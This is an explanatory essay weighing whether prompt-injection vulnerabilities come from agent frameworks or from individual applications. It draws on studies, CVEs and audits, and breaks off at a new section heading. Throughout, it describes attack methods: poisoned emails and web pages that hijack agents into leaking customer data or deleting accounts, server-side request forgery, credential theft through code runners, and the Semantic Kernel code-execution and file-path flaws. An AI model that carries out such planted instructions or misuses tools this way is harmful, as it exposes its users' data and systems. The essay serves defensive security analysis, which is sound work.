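# Whether prompt-injection vulnerabilities come from agent frameworks or from individual applications

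## How prompt injection works and what an agent framework does

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text. The attacker supplies text that, when the model reads it, leads the software to act against the wishes of its user or owner. In a plain chatbot, the damage rarely goes beyond a bad answer. The risk is greater in an agent, where the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as a database query, a web reader or a code runner. An attacker who steers the model may therefore be able to read a customer table or copy a password.

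Many developers start from an agent framework, which is reusable software that connects a model to tools, memory and other agents. Well-known examples are AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and Semantic Kernel. Developers use the framework to build an application, a particular product with its own instructions, tools, data and permissions. When an injection succeeds, the application's developer may have given the agent more access than it needed, the framework may contain a flaw that many products share, or the weakness may be in the language model, in which case changing frameworks would do little. A company needs to know which of these is the cause to decide whether to redesign its product, upgrade a library or plan for attacks that neither step will stop.

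### Why a model cannot tell an order from a quotation

A conventional program can keep its commands separate from the data it processes. For example, a web shop that looks up customers by surname can send the database a fixed command and pass the surname separately, and the database will treat whatever the customer typed as a surname. SQL injection, an attack that makes a database run a command its owner did not intend, works when a programmer pastes the surname into the command instead. Programmers have known for decades that keeping the two separate prevents this attack.

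Language models have no equivalent of the separate slot. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and traces the vulnerability to this lack of separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the output of every tool sit end to end in one context, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model reads these as part of the same text, and they influence its output without controlling it. A sentence in an email that resembles an instruction can also influence the output, and the model sometimes follows it instead of the real instructions.

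Wang and colleagues sort the contents of the context by how far the agent's developer can trust them. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request count as trusted, and tool results count as untrusted. Documents from a reference store and the model's training data count as partly trusted, because most researchers assume they are clean but some attacks poison them. The scheme fits poorly when the user is the attacker, as is sometimes the case. Whether a user deserves trust depends on the product. A developer has more reason to trust five accountants using an internal tool than anyone on the internet using a public help desk, and the people who write a framework cannot know which a developer will build.

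### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the attack. In indirect prompt injection, the attack is in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The idea of indirect injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues (2023). They observed that applications had begun to give models text retrieved from arbitrary places while letting them call outside services, and argued that an attacker could now reach a user remotely. They demonstrated such attacks on test applications they had built and on real systems, including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

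Direct and indirect injection put different people at risk. In a well-designed product, a direct attacker can do only what their own account allows. An indirect attacker needs no account and acts with the access of whoever is using the agent when it opens the page containing the attacker's instructions. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 17 address direct injection and 20 address indirect injection, which dominates the work on agents.

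Definitions of prompt injection vary enough to make studies hard to compare. *LLM01*, an older entry from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, treated direct injection as another name for jailbreaking. Wang and colleagues, however, excluded papers on jailbreaking agents from their search. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition of the OWASP list uses a broader definition that covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user. This would include a customer accidentally confusing an assistant by pasting in an oddly worded document.

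### One request, followed through an agent

Suppose a clerk at a furniture shop asks the shop's AI assistant why a customer's table has not arrived. The application's developer has already written the assistant's standing instructions, chosen one tool that queries the customer database and another that reads and sends the shop's email, and stored the login details both tools need.

When the question comes in, the framework joins the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's question into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request, written in an agreed format, to run the database tool with a certain order number. This request has no effect outside the model until the framework's code reads it, checks that it names a known tool and calls that tool. The tool logs in to the database and fetches the order, which shows that the supplier has not shipped.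 The framework adds this result to the context and calls the model again. The model then requests a search of the mailbox, which turns up an email in which the supplier explains that the oak is late. On the third call, the model writes a reply to the clerk, and the framework ends the loop.

Wang and colleagues describe the same cycle in six steps: the agent receives its prompts, may look up reference documents, may reason about a plan, generates a tool call, executes it, and feeds the result back for another round. The cycle runs in a hosting environment, the server or cloud account that holds the files, passwords and network connections the running code can reach. Some hosts run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access.

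Now suppose the supplier's email contains, besides the news about the oak, a passage that an attacker wrote to make the assistant collect other customers' addresses and email them out. The model treats the passage as part of its task and requests a broader query. The request is well formed, so the framework passes it to the database tool, which runs it under a login that can read every customer's record. The email tool sends the message as usual, and the host allows the outgoing connection. No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but a change to any one of them might have prevented the loss. The model could have ignored the passage, the framework could have held back tool calls prompted by untrusted text, the login could have been restricted to one order at a time, or a network rule could have blocked unknown recipients.

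The layers are also harder to separate than the example suggests, because frameworks commonly ship with ready-made tools, memory stores and prompt templates. If the shop's developer took the database tool from the framework's library and kept its default settings, the login's excessive permissions could be attributed to either the application or the framework. Much of the disagreement about where these vulnerabilities come from is about cases like this.

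### How researchers and practitioners classify the attacks

Wang and colleagues sort attacks by entry point into direct, indirect and supply-chain injection. In supply-chain injection, the attacker plants text in a reference store or in training data before the agent runs. When the attacks are sorted by result, 30 of the 37 attack papers cover attacks on integrity, which for an agent usually means hijacking its goal or its next action. Four cover attacks on confidentiality and two cover attacks on availability, such as trapping the model in endless reasoning. These categories overlap in practice. Data theft through an agent increasingly begins with a hijacked action, as it did in the furniture shop. Prompt-to-SQL injection, where text given to a model leads it to write a harmful database command, can leak or delete data depending on the command.

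This taxonomy mainly classifies attacks by how the attacker produces the text. In 23 of the papers, people or models wrote it using rules of thumb, and in 14 an automated search optimised it. The review also records how much access the attacker had and the kind of victim, such as a coding agent, an agent with memory, or a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and pass messages to one another. It has no category for the framework, so a reader can't tell whether an attack that hijacked a multi-agent system would have failed on different software.

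OWASP bases its lists on what goes wrong in practice, and keeps one for applications that use language models and another for agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security software vendor Invicti, the first list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the second covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences.

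Prompt injection again ranks first on the 2026 language-model list, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP gives excessive agency three main causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An application's developer controls all three, so excessive agency is the class on the list most clearly attributable to the application. But classifying a flaw as excessive agency doesn't show whether the developer chose the excess or accepted it from a framework's defaults.

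OWASP (2026) tested the new ranking against real incidents. According to Invicti, 7,714 incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them were described well enough to classify. This incident data counted for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the attack rarely happens or that the databases file it under its consequences. The databases also tend to show the flaws of frameworks and miss those of private applications, because a CVE, the public identifier for a specific software vulnerability, usually goes to software that many parties install. A badly configured assistant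 inside one company seldom gets one.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) lists ten categories of failure, most with a known incident attached. It does not assign the failures to layers. The table below covers the seven categories closest to prompt injection, and its third and fourth columns are therefore an interpretation based on how each failure works.

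| Category | OWASP's example | Layer it points to | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft's Copilot | Language model, which follows the planted text | Whether the application had to show the model that text, with private data in reach |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Application, which grants the tools | Whether the framework supplied a tool with broad powers |
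| Identity and privilege abuse | None named | Application and hosting environment, which hold the credentials | Whether the framework hands one credential to every tool |
| Agentic supply chain | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents | An outside component | Whether the framework or the developer brought it in |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent | Framework or tool code that runs the model's output | Whether a sandbox would have contained it |
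| Memory and context poisoning | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini | Framework's memory store | Whether the application lets untrusted text into it |
| Insecure communication between agents | None named | Framework's message passing | Whether the application checks who sent a message |

The other three categories are failures that cascade through automated pipelines, people who approve harmful actions because an agent explained them persuasively, and rogue agents that misbehave without being attacked. An injection can trigger the first two, but a comparison of frameworks under attack would not measure the third.

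*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and assigns each vulnerability to one of four layers: perception, brain, action or interaction. These layers are stages in the agent's work, so they don't show whether a flaw is in the framework or the application. An action-layer flaw such as a sandbox escape, for example, can be in a framework's library or in code that an application developer wrote. About 66% of the papers concern perception, where prompt injection enters, and only 4.7% concern action, where tools run and code executes. Researchers have studied how to fool the model far more than what the surrounding software then does, so there is less evidence about the part where frameworks differ.

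### Three meanings of "framework-specific"

People who call a vulnerability framework-specific may have any of three things in mind.

One claim is that changing the framework changes the result of an attack. This can be tested by replacing only the framework and keeping the application, the model and the attack the same, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did with CrewAI and AutoGen. The test is hard to carry out because frameworks add their own wording to the context, describe tools in their own format and have their own rules for retrying a failed call. Leaving these differences in place allows an experimenter to compare the frameworks as developers receive them, while overriding the settings until they match may itself be why the experiment finds little difference.

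Another meaning is that the flaw lies in code the framework's maintainers wrote, and upgrading the framework removes it without any change to the application. Published flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework, are examples. This meaning is the easiest to verify because such a flaw normally has a CVE, a list of affected versions and a fix.

The last claim is that applications inherit the vulnerability from the framework. The framework's code works as documented, but it has an unsafe default setting that exposes every application whose developer doesn't change it. For example, a code runner might run outside a sandbox unless someone turns the sandbox on. A developer who knows about the setting can quickly fix the problem.

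The three tests can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. In the furniture shop example, the framework's ready-made database tool might be able to change and delete records unless the developer restricts it to reading. A poisoned email could then lead the model to request a deletion, and the orders would be lost. The deletion would fail on a rival framework whose tool is read-only by default, so the vulnerability is framework-specific by the substitution test. It is also framework-specific by the inheritance test, but not by the repair test, because the tool worked as documented and there is no bug to fix. The maintainers could fairly say that the developer misconfigured the product, though the developer could reasonably reply that hundreds of others had done the same.

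The pattern reverses if two frameworks rely on the same outside library to read the model's tool requests, and that library has a bug that lets a crafted request run code. Upgrading the library fixes both frameworks, and the language model has little to do with the problem. But swapping one framework for the other changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest a weakness common to all agents. In other cases, only swapping frameworks makes a difference. One framework's template might place tool results where the model gives them more weight, so that attacks succeed somewhat more often, even though there is no bug to patch and no setting that anyone would call unsafe.

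People who disagree about whether injection is framework-specific sometimes disagree about which of these tests matters. Substitution is the relevant test for a buyer choosing between two frameworks. A security team with a product already running needs to know about repair first, then inherited settings.

### Attempted actions and completed harm

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved a goal the researchers defined. Readers need to know that goal to interpret the rate. One study counts an attack as successful when the model requests a forbidden tool call, while another counts it only when the call has run and the stolen record has reached the attacker.

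The relation between the two is a simple product. Let *r* be the share of attempts in which the model requests the harmful action, *e* the share of those requests that the framework and the tool carry out, and *h* the share of executed actions that do the damage the attacker wanted. Then

completed harm = *r* × *e* × *h*.

Suppose two applications use the same model, 60% of attacks on each lead to a harmful request, and the software executes every request. In the first application, the database login can read everything, and 90% of the harmful requests return private data. In the second, a restricted login reduces that to 5%. A study that counts harmful requests would report 60% for both applications and find them equally vulnerable, while one that counts stolen data would report 54% for the first and 3% for the second.

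Counting the harmful tool calls a model requests mostly measures the model, along with whatever the framework and the application added to its context. Counting completed harm also measures the effect of permissions, sandboxes and approval steps. Both counts are valid, but a finding that attacks "work equally well" on two frameworks may only mean that measurement stopped before the frameworks had a chance to differ. Counting completed harm can also make an unreliable framework look secure. A framework that garbles a fifth of all tool calls will lower the rate of completed harm by accident, but it will also fail a fifth of legitimate requests.

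An attack success rate needs a measure of useful work beside it, because an agent that does nothing has a perfect security score. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that some of those acting at the execution stage refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. They also found that 14 of the 37 attack papers use automated optimisation, while evaluations of defences still rely mainly on hand-made attack texts, so a low success rate may show only that the attacks were weak.

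Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts on one system are not fully independent, since a model that resists a given text will often resist it again, but attackers can vary the text. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly urged developers to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable limits on what it can reach. In terms of the formula, he expects *r* to stay above zero and wants developers to work on *e* and *h*.

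## The case that application design is to blame

Those who hold application developers responsible for most of these vulnerabilities argue that a hijacked model's request does damage because a tool accepts dangerous input, a login gives access to too many records, or a server is on an open network. They add that the application's developer made these choices and would carry them over to any other framework. *Agent Audit* (2026), which introduces a program for scanning agents' code, attributes many failures to tool functions that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations, credentials left in deployment files, and connections to outside tools that carry excessive privileges.

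The most direct evidence for this view comes from *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats*, which Jay Chen and Royce Lu of Unit 42 published in May 2025. They compared CrewAI and AutoGen and concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic".

### One assistant, built twice

Chen and Lu attacked an assistant for investors that they had built twice, once on CrewAI and once on AutoGen, with the same instructions, language model and tools. Three agents share the work. An orchestrator receives the customer's request, passes tasks to the other two and writes the reply. A news agent searches the web and reads pages. A stock agent looks up past share prices, runs Python code to draw charts, and has a database tool that can show a customer's portfolio and transactions or buy and sell shares.

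The researchers filled the database with invented customers and trades. The assistant's memory lasts only one session, and every attack began in a new session, so no earlier conversation could influence the result. In eight of the nine attack scenarios, the attacker is a user typing into the assistant. In the ninth, the attacker controls a web page that the assistant reads for someone else.

### What made the nine attacks possible

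Three of the attacks exploited loose instructions to extract the list of agents, each agent's standing instructions, and the descriptions of its tools. Users could talk only to the orchestrator, but it generally forwarded a question to any agent the user named. These attacks don't expose customers' data, but they help an attacker plan others. The ninth scenario, for example, assumes that the attacker who poisons a web page already knows the name of the web-reading tool and the input it expects.

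Two attacks relied on unrestricted network access. In one, the attacker used the web reader, which would fetch any address, to contact a private server that outsiders could not reach directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. In the other, the ninth attack, text planted on a web page led the assistant to send a summary of the user's conversation to an outside site.

Another two attacks took credentials through the code runner, which worked inside a container, a lightweight form of sandbox. Developers often share a folder between the container and the host machine to pass files between them, and code in the container can read any passwords or keys stored there. The second attack targeted the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud provider gives programs information about the machine they run on. That information includes an access token for the machine's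 account, and anyone who obtains it may be able to impersonate the agent or reach other parts of the company's cloud.

The last two attacks went through the database tool. One of its functions was open to SQL injection, so an attacker could have the agent pass it a crafted value and get back other users' transactions. Another function looked up a transaction by its number without checking whose it was. An attacker only had to ask for the number of someone else's transaction, and nothing in the request looked malicious.

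### The same tools without a model

One way to test whether the application is at fault is to imagine replacing the assistant with an ordinary web form that passes the customer's input to the same tools. The third column of the table applies this test, which is an interpretation and not part of Unit 42's study.

| What allowed the attack | What the attacker obtained | Would it remain with an ordinary program? | Mitigations Unit 42 proposed |
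|---|---|---|---|
| Loose instructions (three attacks) | Names of agents, their instructions, descriptions of their tools | No | Stricter instructions, content filtering |
| Unrestricted network access (two) | Access to a private server; a user's conversation | Yes for the server, no for the conversation | Stricter instructions and content filtering for both; checks on tool input for the server |
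| Exposed files or tokens (two) | Credential files; a cloud access token | Yes, if the program also runs users' code | Tighter sandbox, stricter instructions, content filtering |
| Database tool open to SQL injection (one) | Other users' transactions | Yes | Checks on tool input, vulnerability scanning, stricter instructions, content filtering |
| No check on whose record it is (one) | Another user's transaction | Yes | Vulnerability scanning |

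Five of the nine attacks would still work after the change. The two credential thefts are the least certain of these, because few companies would let customers run Python through a web form. The developer added the code runner because a model was there to write the chart code. But once an application has a code runner, the shared folder and the open route to the metadata service are ordinary configuration mistakes.

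The other four attacks, which include the study's only indirect injection, would not work without the model. A form has no instructions to reveal, and a conventional page reader does not act on sentences in the page. The case for blaming application design is therefore weakest for indirect injection, which dominates research on agents.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight classes of web vulnerability, five with documented cases and three that they constructed by analogy. They similarly found that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a database, page or network tool that trusts its output, rather than creating the underlying flaw.

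*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities from software that uses language models. In 75 of them, the model's actions play no part in triggering the flaw. The collection is a benchmark for repair tools, so the proportion does not show how common each kind is in practice.

### What Unit 42 recommended

Chen and Lu wrote that neither framework is "inherently vulnerable". They attributed the risks to language models' limited ability to resist injection and to misconfigured or vulnerable tools. Only the tools are clearly the application developer's responsibility, so this conclusion places only part of the blame on applications.

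Their mitigations follow the same division. Stricter instructions forbid agents to disclose their setup, narrow each agent's duties and limit what it may pass to a tool. Content filters inspect incoming and outgoing messages. Both reduce the chance that an attack gets through, but Chen and Lu warned that advanced injections could still get past hardened instructions. The other measures apply whether or not the model has been fooled. Tools should check the type, format and range of their inputs, and developers should scan the tools for known kinds of flaw. The sandbox should block internal addresses, allow only the outside domains it needs, share as few folders as possible and drop system privileges that the code does not use.

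Unit 42 proposed only scanning as a defense against the missing ownership check, since a filter would find nothing suspicious in the request. Scanning can reveal the gap, but the developer then has to write the check. The theft of the conversation is harder to prevent, and Unit 42 listed only stricter instructions and content filtering as defenses. Limiting the web reader to approved sites would also help, but it would make the assistant less useful for finding news.

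### How much the comparison can show

Both versions, including the AutoGen one, used CrewAI's own search tool and web reader, so the study could not reveal a flaw in one framework's tools that the other's lacked. The web reader that would fetch a private address was a ready-made framework component, so by the inheritance test that weakness belongs partly to the framework. Later disclosures strengthen the objection. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes four vulnerabilities in CrewAI's own tools and defaults, which its maintainers went on to fix in the framework.

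In Unit 42's defence, an experimenter has to hold the tools constant to find out whether anything else in the framework matters, such as how it runs the agent's cycle or passes work between agents. The AutoGen version also showed that a flaw in a web reader goes with it to another framework, and a developer can replace that tool without changing frameworks. These points strongly support the narrow finding that the frameworks' coordinating code did not prevent the attacks. They give less support to the broader claim that neither framework is inherently vulnerable, because the experiment left most of each framework's own library untested.

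Chen and Lu also worded the attacks differently for the two versions, because CrewAI's orchestrator delegates tasks to other agents, while AutoGen's uses built-in tools to transfer the conversation to them. The attacks had the same goals, but a text that worked on one version might have failed on the other. Real attackers adapt their texts too, and a framework that resists only attacks written for another framework offers little protection. But the effort of adapting matters when an attacker plants one text on a public page for many different agents to read.

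Another limitation is that the experiment used one model, so Chen and Lu's remark that the risks are not specific to any model goes beyond their own evidence. Unit 42's article does not name the model, but *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025), which followed up with 130 tests across five models and the same two frameworks, identifies it as GPT-4o.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian provide a partial check, because they kept the application the same and changed the model. They built a concert-ticket site whose assistant had one tool, which could fetch any web address. The same server hosted an administrative interface that outside visitors could not reach. In April 2026 they ran each attack ten times on each of seven models. An attack that made the assistant delete a user's account succeeded in all ten trials on five models and in none on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Another,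 meant to make the assistant retrieve and repeat private user records, succeeded every time on three models, seven times on Gemini 3 Pro and never on the other three. The ten trials took place within one conversation, so they were not independent.

The unsafe tool was identical in every case, and a check in its code that refused internal addresses would have stopped these attacks on all seven models. This supports the view that the flaw was in the application. But if Unit 42 had used one of the two models that never complied, it might have reported far fewer successful attacks on the same badly built software. A developer who tests only with a resistant model could also leave such a flaw in place and later make it exploitable by switching to a cheaper model.

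The most serious gap is that Unit 42 reported no success rates or repeated trials. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. If an attack succeeded nine times in ten on one framework and once in ten on the other, a single successful demonstration on each would not reveal the difference. This matters less for the function that ignores ownership, because it will return another customer's record whenever the agent calls it with that number, so one success establishes the flaw. The extraction of instructions and the poisoned page depend on whether the model complies, so a buyer would mainly want to know how often those attacks succeed.

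Two agents with similar overall attack success rates can respond differently to a change of model. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) compares two web-browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, under attacks hidden in web content and aimed at twelve harmful objectives. Overall, 55.13% of attacks succeeded on NanoBrowser and 53.42% on BrowserUse. But replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 26.92 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by only 0.86 on BrowserUse. These figures imply that NanoBrowser's rate was about 11 points lower than BrowserUse's with GPT-5 and about 15 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A comparison that used only one model, like Unit 42's, could therefore have favoured either agent.

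Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The article promotes the company's products, including a content filter for agents, and recommends content filtering for eight of the nine attacks. A risk that affects every framework creates a larger market than a bug that one maintainer can fix. But Chen and Lu published their code and data, so other researchers can rerun the attacks, and several of their recommendations require no purchase. Security engineers also knew about flaws like those in the database tool long before agents existed. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the article's emphasis on filters than to doubt that the attacks worked.

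### Audits of working products

Chen and Lu wrote the vulnerable application themselves, so their study cannot show how often real developers make the same mistakes. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited five popular open-source agents for software engineering: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Their system maps the routes by which outside input can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, then attempts an attack along each route with the agent's own defences switched on. It confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them in a running agent, and 12 of these have received CVE numbers. About 63% of the candidate routes led to a real flaw.

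The flaws included code injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and server-side request forgery. Lv and colleagues traced them to the way each agent's code handles model output and connects it to outside resources, as one would expect if application design were to blame. Using the same method, they also found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a product developers use to build other agents. Auditors who examine only finished applications will tend to find application flaws, so their counts can't be used to estimate what share of all flaws lies in frameworks.

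In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) asked whether commercial products do better, since companies usually review their code more strictly. They described IBM Research's 2025 tests of two products, a coding assistant and a platform where customers design their own agents. Both products had poorly isolated containers that could make outside connections, and both let an intruder reach data beyond the task at hand. On the design platform, users could also run code on the company's servers through a testing interface that bypassed the model entirely, so changing the model would not have fixed that weakness.

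The coding assistant's developers had reasoned that a user who asked the agent to look at a problem report consented to everything the agent did next. But an attacker could hide text in the report that the user would not see. The developers had also assumed that cloud servers secure enough for their earlier products would be secure enough for an agent. Both were product decisions that no framework imposed. However, two products are too few to estimate a general rate.

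### Surveys of deployed applications

The first large test of commercial products came before most current agents. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried known attack texts on ten products. The attacks only partly worked, and only on two of the products. Some products treated the user's input as material to analyse, not as a question to answer. Others required a fixed format, or worked through several steps under a time limit that the attack exceeded. These features gave some protection, though developers may not have intended them as defences.

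The team then built an automated tool that inferred an application's function from its replies and revised the attack after each failure. The attacks had five goals: revealing the application's instructions, writing unrelated code, altering a reply, composing spam and asking users for personal information. The team ran each attack five times, and the tool achieved at least one goal on 31 of 36 applications. Ten vendors, including the note-taking company Notion, confirmed the findings.

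The finding that attacks succeeded against 31 of 36 products only partly supports the claim that poor application design is to blame, though researchers often cite it as evidence. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the application produced the text they wanted, so the figure measures how easily an outsider could redirect the model and is only weak evidence of the damage an attacker could do through tools. They could not see how the vendors had built their products, so they could not compare frameworks. When 31 products from many companies fail in the same way, a common weakness in the models is at least as good an explanation as 31 separate design mistakes.

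The five applications that resisted are more informative about design. Three used models specialised for a narrow task, one put the model's output through several rounds of processing, and one combined a language model with speech generation. Limits on the length and format of output also partly protected two of the applications that failed. Attacks on these two succeeded in all five attempts at three of the goals, but in only one of five attempts each for spam and for requests for personal information. All these results come from 2023 models.

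*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and much larger survey. The researchers studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made software that connects a website to a commercial model, and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Plugins are simpler than most agent frameworks but resemble them in that many site owners rely on one supplier's code. Unlike earlier surveys, this one examined the plugins' behaviour separately from each owner's settings.

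Stricter instructions from the chatbot's owner made some attacks less successful. In a simulated shop tested with 11 models, the researchers forged earlier messages from the chatbot to make it write computer code, which was outside its job. This worked in 59% of runs under loose instructions, 38% under stricter ones and 15% when the instructions specifically ruled out coding. Stricter instructions did not reduce the misuse of tools. When the researchers tried to make the chatbot post an attacker's link in a company-wide message channel, using only what an ordinary visitor could type, they succeeded in 37% or 38% of runs under every set of instructions. Unit 42's advice to tighten instructions may therefore do more to prevent attacks that extract information than those that misuse tools.

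Site owners are less clearly to blame for loose instructions. Kaya and colleagues recovered the instructions of 219 live chatbots and found that 76% were minor variations on templates from the plugin or another source, so most owners had accepted somebody else's choice. The researchers also checked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. In 13 of them, the chatbot repeated details from customer reviews, so anyone who could post a review there could add text to the model's input. The owners had chosen to publish reviews, but the plugin did not distinguish the shop's own product descriptions from what strangers had written.

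Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, also accepted a conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether the visitor had altered it. On 300 live sites, a plain request for the chatbot's instructions succeeded 1% of the time, and a forged message posing as the developer's raised the success rate to 56%. Site owners could not have fixed this by changing their settings. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the supplier of the most popular plugin fixed it in the plugin itself, which thousands of sites used.

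## The case that frameworks create weaknesses of their own

The forged-history flaw was in chatbot plugin code that thousands of site owners had installed but not written. People who blame agent frameworks argue that frameworks spread flaws in a similar way. A framework's maintainers write the code that turns a model's output into a database query, a file operation or a running program, and they choose the default settings. A mistake in either can affect every application that uses that part of the framework.

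Suppose 10,000 applications run on one framework, and one in twenty uses its flawed search component. A single coding error then puts 500 applications at risk, and an attacker who studies the framework's public code can try the same attack on all of them. Poor application design would have the same effect only if 500 teams made the mistake separately.

Microsoft made this argument in May 2026, when it described two critical flaws its researchers had found in its own framework, Semantic Kernel. It compared frameworks to an operating system for agents and wrote that a single vulnerability in how they connect model output to tools "carries systemic risk". In its view, the model had worked as designed when it turned language into tool requests, and the fault lay in the framework and tools that accepted those requests without checking them.

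Shahar Tal, who works on agent security at Check Point, went further in an August 2026 podcast interview, Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. He and his colleague Yarden Porat had audited LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and agent software from Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. They reported 21 findings, which led to 12 CVEs, and found something serious in nearly every framework. Tal said that a problem in the framework layer "affects every agent", whatever tools the developer has installed, though the individual flaws mostly support a narrower claim.

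### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, is in the search function of Semantic Kernel's Python version. Microsoft demonstrated it on a hotel finder that its researchers had built. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model requests a search with "Paris" as the city, and the framework filters its records by that value. By default, the framework inserted the value into a short piece of Python code and ran it, the same mistake that allows SQL injection in databases. An attacker who could influence the value could therefore run other code on the machine that hosted the agent.

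Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added a check that rejected code containing certain forbidden names. They had also removed Python's built-in functions from the environment in which the filter ran. Microsoft's researchers got past both defences. A list of forbidden names works only if it covers every route to a dangerous function, and Python offers many. The repaired version relies mainly on permitting only a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons.

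The developer of a hotel finder would have had little chance of noticing this. To the application, the component was a search function that took a city name, and the developer's own code never ran the model's output as a program.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, is in the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python code in a cloud sandbox, away from the machine where the agent runs. Two helper functions on the agent's machine move files into and out of the sandbox. The maintainers had mistakenly labeled the download function as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the agent's machine to save a file, and no check limited the location. An attacker who steered the model could use this to get a harmful program out of the sandbox and eventually take over the agent's machine.

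Microsoft found a similar problem in the upload function of both the Python and .NET versions. The function accepted any file path, so an injection could copy private files, including credentials, from the host into the sandbox.

Replacing the model with an ordinary web form, as in the test applied to Unit 42's nine attacks, gives a different result for each CVE. A form that passed a visitor's city to the same search component would be just as vulnerable, and might be easier to attack because the visitor would not have to get the text past a model. The download flaw would disappear, because in an ordinary program only the developer's code would call that function. This particular mistake is possible only in software that offers functions to a model, although web developers also sometimes expose internal functions to the public by accident.

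### Which applications were at risk, and what upgrading fixed

An application was vulnerable to the search flaw if it used a version of the Python package older than 1.39.4 and its agent's search plugin used the in-memory store with the default filter. To exploit the flaw, an attacker also needed a way to influence what the agent read.

Microsoft described any application on a .NET version older than 1.71.0 as vulnerable to the download flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an entry in a public database of security advisories, limits the flaw to those applications that also use the sandbox plugin. The narrower condition fits Microsoft's own explanation better, because the download function belongs to that plugin.

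Microsoft told developers affected by the search flaw, "You don't need to rewrite your agent", and said much the same about the download flaw. Upgrading to version 1.39.4 or 1.71.0 was enough, so both flaws are framework-specific by the repair test.

An upgrade cannot undo an earlier break-in, however. Microsoft advised companies to look for suspicious activity throughout the period they had run a vulnerable version. If they found any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace any credentials the agent could reach. Microsoft also made the new path checks on uploads optional, so part of the protection still depends on the application's developer.

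Developers could also have protected themselves without upgrading. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the official record of the search flaw, lists avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround. For the download flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggests a filter in the application that checks file paths against an approved list before any transfer. The path filter is weak evidence that application developers were at fault, because to add it in advance they would have had to know about a tool that the maintainers had exposed by accident. The advice about the in-memory store does more to weaken the case against frameworks, because a team that used the store in a public product may have chosen it for convenience during a trial and never replaced it.

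There is little evidence of actual harm. On 9 February 2026, three days after GitLab listed the download flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of it. Microsoft demonstrated the search flaw on its own test application and named no victims. Microsoft also used its write-up to promote its security products, but the failures it described were in its own framework, which is a reason to trust the technical findings.

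### AutoGen Studio and CrewAI

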